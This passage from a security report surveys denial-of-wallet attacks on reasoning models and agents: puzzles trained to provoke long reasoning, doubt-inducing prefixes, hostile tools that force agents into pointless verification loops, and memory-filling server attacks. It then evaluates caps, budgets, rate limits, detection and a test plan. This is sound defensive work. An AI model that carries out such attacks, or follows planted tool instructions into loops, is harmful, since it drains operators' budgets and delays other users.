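ReasoningBomb puts the whole attack into the question. Liu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make other models reason at length. They first fine-tuned it on puzzles that fitted a limit of 128, 256 or 512 tokens, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for puzzles likely to cause long reasoning.

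Scoring a puzzle by running the target model and counting its tokens gets slower as the puzzles become more effective. In one test, a weak puzzle took 23 seconds to score and a strong one took 191. Liu and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the output length from the internal state of an open model that had just read the puzzle. Each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds. The predictions were only moderately accurate (a correlation of 0.56 on new puzzles), but training the attacker mainly required telling which of two puzzles would produce the longer output. An additional reward for variety stopped the attacker from repeating the same puzzle.

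With the 256-token limit, ten models generated an average of 18,759 tokens in response to the puzzles. Kimi-K2, which isn't a reasoning model, generated 2,688, and MiniMax-M2 generated 30,924. Among the commercial models, GPT-5 generated 6,783, Gemini 3 21,646, and Claude 4.5 24,701.

The paper reports two different measures, "6–7×" and "286.7×". The 286.7 is an amplification ratio from the 128-token setting, where an average puzzle of 60 tokens produced 17,096 tokens of output. The 6 to 7 is the ratio of the attack's output to the output from ordinary questions, averaged over a set of simple factual questions (1,158 tokens) and a set of trick questions (4,267). That multiple depends heavily on which requests count as ordinary. The attack's 18,759 tokens of output are 16 times the output for a simple factual question, but only 1.6 times that for a problem from AIME, an American maths competition.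 An ordinary AIME problem has an amplification ratio of about 97, so a high ratio doesn't identify an attack.

The special training helped less than it appears from these numbers. When Liu and colleagues generated puzzles using a language model without that training, they still got an average of 13,904 tokens, about three-quarters of the best result. An operator should assume that an attacker with no particular skill can achieve most of this effect.

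### Results on newer models

Several attacks from 2026 increased output length by larger multiples. Wang, Cao and colleagues recombined the premises and questions of maths problems so that they no longer made sense. They used a genetic algorithm to select the versions that caused the longest reasoning and the most words of hesitation, which produced responses up to 26.1 times the normal length. In the Chatter Attack, Miao and colleagues added a 20-token prefix that makes the model express doubt from the start of its answer and continue doing so. This increased output on school maths problems from 424 to 13,346 tokens on the 7-billion-parameter model, or 31.5 times. On two larger models, the increases were 3.3 and 7.8 times. Accuracy on the small model fell from 99% to 70%, mainly because many answers hit the output limit before they were finished, so users would probably notice.

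The most useful comparison is in *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (Mou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which tests RolePlay, OverThink and the genetic attack on the same models. RolePlay, the paper's own attack, assigns the model a character who keeps checking and doubting the work. The multiples below count reasoning and visible output together.

| Model | Normal tokens | OverThink | Genetic attack | RolePlay |
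|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,936 | 2.2× | 4.7× | 7.6× |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4,017 | 1.1× | 2.2× | 5.5× |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,445 | 3.2× | 4.0× | 5.1× |
| GPT-5 nano | 3,340 | 2.0× | 1.8× | 2.5× |

OverThink and the genetic attack did far worse here than in their inventors' tests, probably in part because the models already wrote thousands of tokens for these questions. OverThink added nearly 10,000 tokens on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that only tripled the total. Mou and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing better, and they tested OverThink without a retrieved web page, a use it wasn't designed for.

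The number of tokens is a better guide for capacity planning than the multiple. RolePlay made Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro generate about 22,000 tokens each, close to what ReasoningBomb got from Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. An operator of a reasoning model without a tight cap should expect a single hostile question to use tens of thousands of tokens.

### Agents that keep going

An output cap applies to one run of the model, but an agent runs the model many times for one task. With *n* steps and a cap of *M* tokens per step, it can write up to *n* × *M* tokens. It also rereads the conversation at each step. If the conversation starts with *c* tokens and each step adds *a* more, the total input is

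$$T_{\text{input, total}} = nc + a\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If an agent's context starts at 4,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step, the agent reads a total of 130,000 tokens over ten steps and 460,000 over twenty, so doubling the number of steps more than triples the input.

*Malfunction amplification*, an attack described by Zhang and colleagues in 2024, exploits this by steering an agent into repeated or irrelevant actions. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Max Tokens* that this often makes the task fail, which can alert the user. Their own attack lets the agent finish the task. They assume that the attacker controls a tool the agent uses through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. The tool requires the agent to complete several rounds of pointless verification, writing out a long list in each, before it returns the correct result.

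In a simulator with six models, this multiplied output by 66 to 658. The increase was largest for Mistral Large, which normally wrote 87 tokens and wrote 57,255 under attack. Llama 3.3 wrote more, 81,830 tokens, but from a baseline of 260. It still completed 96.2% of the tasks on one test set, compared with 98.1% normally. A cap of 16,384 tokens per run did not stop the attack because the agent spread its output over several runs.

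In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and their co-authors (2026) tried a similar loop in OpenClaw, an agent program that people use, and paid the real bills. The median increase in input tokens was between 2.7 and 16.4 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These numbers are much lower partly because a real agent already uses many input tokens without an attack, since it rereads its system prompt and the descriptions of all its installed skills at every step. Some agents also wrote a short script to produce the required list instead of writing it out token by token, which reduced the added cost but didn't eliminate it.

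Some failed attempts still cost a lot, so a test that records only completed tasks will underestimate the damage. An operator should add up input, output and reasoning tokens over the whole task, and record the number of model calls, tool calls and retries. The team switched off scheduled tasks to limit the bill, but in normal use a schedule could start the same loop repeatedly with nobody watching.

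A hostile tool can also waste money without an explicit loop. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes tools that return oversized results, plant text that stays in the conversation and adds to the input at every later step, or report errors that make the agent retry and replan. A broken tool could have the same effect, so simulated timeouts and error messages belong in the test.

Delegation can multiply the computation a request uses. If an agent starts three copies of itself and each copy does the same, four rounds of delegation produce 121 agents, including the original. Each agent rereads its own conversation, and a limit on steps per agent does not limit the number of agents. Testers should therefore attribute the tokens used by all the agents to the original request.

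### When one request delays other users

A long answer costs money, but it doesn't necessarily slow down other users. Modern servers use continuous batching, adding and removing requests after each token instead of waiting for a whole group to finish. A short request can therefore start and finish while a long one is still running. Wang, Fan and colleagues filled 50 to 75% of a test server's traffic with requests designed to produce long outputs. Other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer.

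This protection lasts only while the server has memory to spare. The same team's attack, Fill and Squeeze, first uses long outputs to fill the memory in which the server keeps its intermediate results. New requests then have to queue, and a large one at the front blocks smaller ones that would fit. Next, the attacker sends short requests that push the server just over its limit, so it has to interrupt running requests to free memory and later recompute or reload their intermediate results. To time these steps from outside, the attacker measures the delay between tokens in the responses to their own requests, which grows as the memory fills.

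The study is the source of a reported 280-fold slowdown. Its introduction gives a 20- to 280-fold increase in the wait for the first token, but its abstract gives 75- to 742-fold. With plain-text prompts, the average wait rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B and from 0.13 to 98 seconds on Gemma3-12B. Each attack cost less than a dollar at the prices the team assumed.

These results depend on the server's settings. The team used vLLM, a popular serving program, with its default first-come, first-served queue, one pool of memory for all users, no memory quota per user, and token-by-token output. The main tests ran on a single graphics processor. With the attack at the same strength, spreading the model over four processors greatly reduced the delay, and spreading it over eight made the attack ineffective.

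Miao and colleagues found that the wait for a first token doubled or tripled when 10% of requests were Chatter attacks. This seems to contradict the claim that long outputs barely affect other users, but the server's memory use also rose sharply, which may explain the difference. A useful load test should therefore increase hostile traffic until the memory is full, and measure how long ordinary users wait before and after that point.

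Mixture-of-experts models can have another shared bottleneck in their sub-networks, called experts. Hayes and colleagues showed that one user's input can fill an expert's capacity and affect other requests in the same batch. This requires that each expert has a fixed limit on the tokens it accepts per batch, that the batch mixes different users' requests, and that the attacker's tokens are assigned to the expert before the victim's. The victim's tokens may then skip the expert or go to a less suitable one, so the answer can get worse without getting slower. To test for this, an operator can turn off random sampling, send the same prompts alone and in a crowded batch, and look for differences in the answers larger than the usual numerical noise.

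## Setting limits and checking that they hold

No single control covers request floods, computationally heavy requests and stolen accounts, so an operator needs several and has to know what each can stop. MITRE added the most relevant advice, Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (AML.M0036), to ATLAS on 31 July 2026. It recommends limiting the number of requests and the input, output, running time and memory of each piece of work. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of a separate guide to AI security, adds access control, rate limits and monitoring.

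Miao and colleagues compared several of these controls on one emulated service, using a black-box version of their Chatter attack.

| Situation | Requests running at once | Memory used for intermediate results |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% |
| Attack, no control | 17.4 | 17.3% |
| Output cap | 6.2 | 3.0% |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 | 16.3% |
| Blocking the attacker's network address | 7.4 | 7.6% |
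| The same, when the attacker changes address | 19.3 | 18.7% |
| Detecting repetitive output | 9.1 | 9.2% |
| Detecting excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% |

The output cap worked as well as any other control, but still left about three times the normal number of requests running. The load was slightly higher with useless address blocking than with no control, which suggests that differences of one or two requests are noise. If so, the per-user rate limit may have done nothing. The ranking also depends on where the team set each limit. Memory never came close to full, so the test doesn't cover the long queues that form when memory fills up.

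### Keys and spending caps

OWASP recommends giving programs and agents credentials that expire quickly, rotate automatically and work only for particular services, instead of shared keys that never change. A thief who copies such a credential has less time to use it and can run fewer models. Strong authentication, such as a second factor at login, protects the accounts that can create new keys. Operators should also remove the permission to switch on AI services that nobody uses, since some LLMjacking victims had never enabled the service they were billed for.

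These measures don't stop a customer who abuses a valid account. They also don't stop an agent that has read planted instructions, because it still logs in correctly.

A spending cap that blocks requests limits the loss when a key leaks, but some caps only send an alert. The Mexican developers who lost $82,000 in 48 hours lost an average of about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, a blocking cap of $500 would have ended the theft after about 18 minutes. If the cap had only sent an email, and somebody had read it eight hours later, the bill would have reached about $14,000 by then.

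On a provider's settings page, "budget" and "limit" can each mean a cap that blocks requests or a threshold that only triggers an alert. The operator can find out which by setting a cap of a few dollars on a test account and sending requests past it. If the cap relies on delayed billing data, some spending will exceed it, and the test will also show how much.

If a spending cap blocks further requests, an attacker who can reach it can shut the service down, turning denial of wallet into denial of service. Separate caps for each application and customer keep one exhausted budget from cutting off everyone.

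### Rate limits by request and by token

Liu and colleagues point out that providers mainly limit users by number of requests or by subscription tier, not by tokens. On Qwen3-32B, which they used in several tests, simple factual questions produced an average of 1,394 output tokens each, and ReasoningBomb puzzles produced an average of 24,024. An account allowed 20 requests a minute could make the model write about 28,000 tokens a minute with the factual questions, or about 480,000 with the puzzles. A limit of 100,000 tokens a minute would allow 71 of the factual questions but only four of the puzzles.

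Request limits alone are also not enough against sponge examples. Shumailov and colleagues measured 6-second responses from Azure's translator. If it was working that whole time, ten such requests a minute would keep one worker constantly busy, and few request limits are strict enough to prevent that.

A token limit is harder to enforce because nobody knows the length of an answer when the request arrives. If the server counts tokens only afterwards, an account can exceed its limit many times over by sending 50 requests at once. It is safer to reserve enough tokens for the longest possible answer at the start and return the unused ones at the end. With an output cap of 16,384 tokens, a limit of 100,000 then allows six requests at a time.

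Request limits help against floods and against attackers who have to experiment. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query a minute. Request limits do little against an attack prepared on another model. They can also be unsafe for systems such as emergency dispatch, where refusing a request may do more harm than the attack.

Attackers can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. OWASP suggests also limiting total use and making accounts harder to create, for example by verifying identity. The total limit protects the hardware and the budget, but once an attacker has used it up, the service refuses honest users too.

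The limits themselves also need protection. OWASP's references include an incident at the software company Sourcegraph that involved manipulated API limits. Permission to change a limit should be as restricted as permission to create an API key.

### Caps on a single request

An input limit stops oversized documents and should count tokens, not characters. It would not stop the shortest ReasoningBomb puzzles, which averaged only 60 tokens. Limiting those requires an output cap that includes reasoning tokens.

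How much does a cap help? If a fraction *f* of requests is hostile, and hostile and honest requests average *a* and *b* output tokens, the attacker's share of the computing is roughly

$$\text{hostile share} = \frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)b}$$

The calculated column below is this report's own. It applies this formula to token counts that Liu and colleagues measured on Qwen3-32B, with 10% hostile traffic and *b* = 1,394. It assumes that every puzzle reaches the cap, except under the 32K cap, where *a* is the measured average of 24,024. The other columns come from the ReasoningBomb paper's simulation of a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival.

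| Output cap | Hostile share, calculated | Hostile share, simulated | Fall in honest requests completed per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 25% | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8K | 40% | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16K | 57% | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32K | 66% | 64.3% | 49.8% |

The match is close but only approximate, because the inputs come from a separate test. The simulation is also rough. On a fully busy server, honest throughput should fall by about the same percentage as the attacker's share of the computing, but under the 32K cap it fell by only half, perhaps because the honest requests in that run were shorter. At 1% hostile traffic, a single puzzle among 100 requests, the attacker still took 20.7% of the computing time.

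The honest traffic in this example is also unusually light. If honest users submitted competition maths problems instead, which averaged 12,662 tokens on the same model, the formula would put the attacker's share at only about 17% under the 32K cap.

A cap of 8,192 tokens would also cut off many of those maths problems before the model reached an answer, and the user would probably try again. The right cap depends on the model as well, since the same problems averaged 2,222 tokens on GPT-5 and 23,191 on Nemotron-3. For this reason, Liu and colleagues expect providers of reasoning models to choose caps of 16K to 32K tokens, the range in which the attack does most damage. An operator with a narrower purpose, such as a shop running a chatbot that doesn't need to solve competition maths, can set a much lower cap.

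Asking the model to be brief does not replace a cap on its output. Miao and colleagues tested Chain of Draft, a prompting method that asks for very short reasoning steps, as a defence against the white-box Chatter attack on school maths problems. Output fell from 13,346 tokens to 5,088, which was still 12 times the normal length, and accuracy fell from 70% to 35%.

For models that don't generate tokens, Shumailov and colleagues propose an equivalent limit, called a cut-off threshold. Before deployment, the operator measures how much time or energy natural inputs need and sets a maximum. The operator then stops any inference that exceeds it, which limits the worst case even if nobody can recognise the attack. A threshold set at the slowest 1% of natural inputs will also stop about 1% of legitimate inputs. That may be acceptable for a translation service, but a car's vision system can't simply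 drop a frame, so it needs either enough spare capacity for the worst case or a safe fallback.

A time limit works the same way, and also covers delays outside the model, such as a slow tool. It has to cancel the work on the server, because if it only closes the user's connection, the model may keep writing an answer that nobody will read.

### Budgets for agents

Because agents make many model calls, MITRE recommends limiting their iterations, retries, tool calls, parallel tasks, depth of delegation and spending across the whole workflow. OWASP adds that software outside the agent must enforce these limits. An agent that has accepted planted instructions can't be relied on to stop itself.

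*Bounded Autonomy* describes such a system. A trusted program divides the task into subtasks and gives each a single token budget, based on how many tokens similar benign tasks needed. All model and tool calls pass through a gateway. Before each model call, the gateway sets aside enough tokens for the full input and the longest permitted output, and afterward it returns any unused tokens. If a subtask runs out, it can draw on a fixed reserve shared by the whole task. Retrying or restarting never refills the reserve, so total use can't exceed the limit set at the start.

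The researchers compared agents with and without these controls on customer-service tasks, using the model Qwen3.8-Flash. The table gives the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Average tokens without budgets | Average tokens with budgets | Tasks completed, without and with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% and 76% |
| Oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower with budgets |
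| Planted text that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| Repeated timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

The budgets removed about 96% of the extra tokens caused by oversized results, 65% of those caused by planted text and 30% of those caused by timeouts. With the budgets in place, however, the agent finished noticeably fewer tasks when it encountered planted text. The timeouts had added few tokens, so there was less to save.

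Legitimate tasks used almost no extra tokens on average, though telecom tasks used 9% more. The method also depends on knowing how many tokens an ordinary task uses and on checking independently that each step is complete, for example by looking up an order. Both are harder in open-ended research or programming. A limit on total tokens per user request, including tokens used by any agents it starts, is cruder but much easier to add.

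### Sharing hardware between accounts

Under a first-come, first-served queue, whoever sends the most work gets the most computing time. Fair sharing divides the time between accounts instead. A scheduler can do this by keeping a running count of the tokens processed for each account and serving the waiting account with the lowest count. It has to add output tokens to the count as the model generates them.

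If computing is shared equally among ten busy accounts and an attacker holds one of them, the attacker gets a tenth of the computing, however long the attacker's requests are. If the attacker opens nine more accounts, the share rises to 10 out of 19, or 53%. Fair sharing therefore depends on the checks on new accounts. It also doesn't limit the bill, because an attacker can use any capacity that the other accounts leave idle.

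Memory needs its own quota, because a scheduler that divides only computing time may still let one account fill the memory with long answers. The Fill and Squeeze attack made other users wait this way. OWASP also advises limiting the queue and keeping part of the service running under heavy load. For example, a server whose memory is nearly full could temporarily lower the output cap, or refuse new long jobs while still answering short ones.

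### What detection catches

Filters work well against attacks that look strange. Liu and colleagues combined a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, with GPT-4o, which they used to judge whether a prompt was meant to cause excessive reasoning. They also had GPT-4o read the first 2,000 tokens of each answer. Together, these checks caught every prompt from Engorgio, which generates gibberish, and from AutoDoS, whose prompts average over 5,000 tokens. They caught 10% of OverThink's prompts and 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's.

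The checks wrongly flagged none of the responses to simple factual questions and 1.1% of the responses to competition maths. On hard questions, they therefore flagged attacks barely more often than normal responses. The 1.1% figure is uncertain because it probably represents a single response. The exam has 30 problems and the team ran each prompt three times, which gives 90 responses in total.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can block more legitimate requests than attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests will block about ten of them for every attack it could catch.

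Newer defences look at different signals, and the evidence for them against a determined attacker is still thin:

- *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) predicts the length of the reasoning before the model starts to write. The researchers tested it on 100 ordinary questions and versions altered by the OverThink attack, and see potential for detection. A long prediction can also mean that an honest question is hard.
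- *ROM* (2026) watches the model's internal state for the point where it already has a sufficient answer but keeps going. Its training labels treat everything up to the first correct solution as useful work, so it may miss puzzles that keep the model from reaching one.
- *SHIELD* (2026) uses a separate language model to screen prompts and stores suspicious ones so that it can recognise similar prompts later. Attackers can target the screening model too, so it runs under a tight token limit, and a prompt that exhausts the limit counts as suspicious. Varied attacks make this kind of matching harder. ReasoningBomb's reward for variety cut the average similarity between its puzzles from 0.99 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical.

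Attackers are also adapting. *FragToken* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model write ordinary-looking text using more, smaller tokens than necessary. The visible answer doesn't grow in proportion to the token count, and the defences tested flagged the attack about as often as harmless behaviour. A monitor that counts characters would miss the attack, but a token cap would still end the answer. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, likewise calls resource limits effective and leaves detecting hostile prompts to further research.

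Detection is better at finding problems across many requests than at judging a single prompt. An operator can track each account's tokens, cost and running time and compare them with its past use. A sudden change is a reason to lower the account's limit or call the customer before considering a ban.

### A test plan

The operator should run these tests on a separate copy of the service, or on a test account with its own small spending cap.

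1. Decide in advance what counts as a pass and when to stop, as MITRE advises. A pass might mean that honest users wait no more than twice as long when 10% of traffic is hostile.
2. Record waiting times, completed requests, memory and cost under normal traffic, using the profiling method described earlier.
3. Test each limit with the others switched off. To test the output cap, suppress the end-of-sequence token and check on the server that the model stops writing.
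4. Send many requests at the same moment from one account, then spread the same traffic over ten accounts.
5. Switch on all the controls and run the load test described earlier, starting with hostile shares of 1%, 5% and 10%. Stop when the memory is full or the controls hold it steady.
6. Repeat the earlier agent measurements with the budgets switched on, using a tool that times out, one that returns far too much text and one that demands repeated checks.
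7. Run a set of difficult honest tasks and count how many the controls cut off, delay or flag.
8. Spend past the cap. Then revoke a key, and time how long the provider continues to accept it and how long the legitimate application takes to recover.

Any failure should become a permanent test, rerun whenever the model, the serving software or the provider's terms change. The following signs can appear in tests or in live use.

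| Sign of failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model keeps writing after a timeout | The timeout closes the connection but doesn't cancel the work |
| Tokens rise while requests stay level | Costly requests, or a stolen key running longer jobs |
| Many answers end exactly at the output cap | An attack, or a cap too low for honest work |
| Spending continues past the cap | The cap only sends alerts, or billing data arrives late |
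| Many new accounts each stay just below their limit | One attacker has divided the traffic |
| An agent completes its usual tasks at a much higher cost | A hostile or broken tool |
| Waiting times jump when memory fills | No memory quota for each account |
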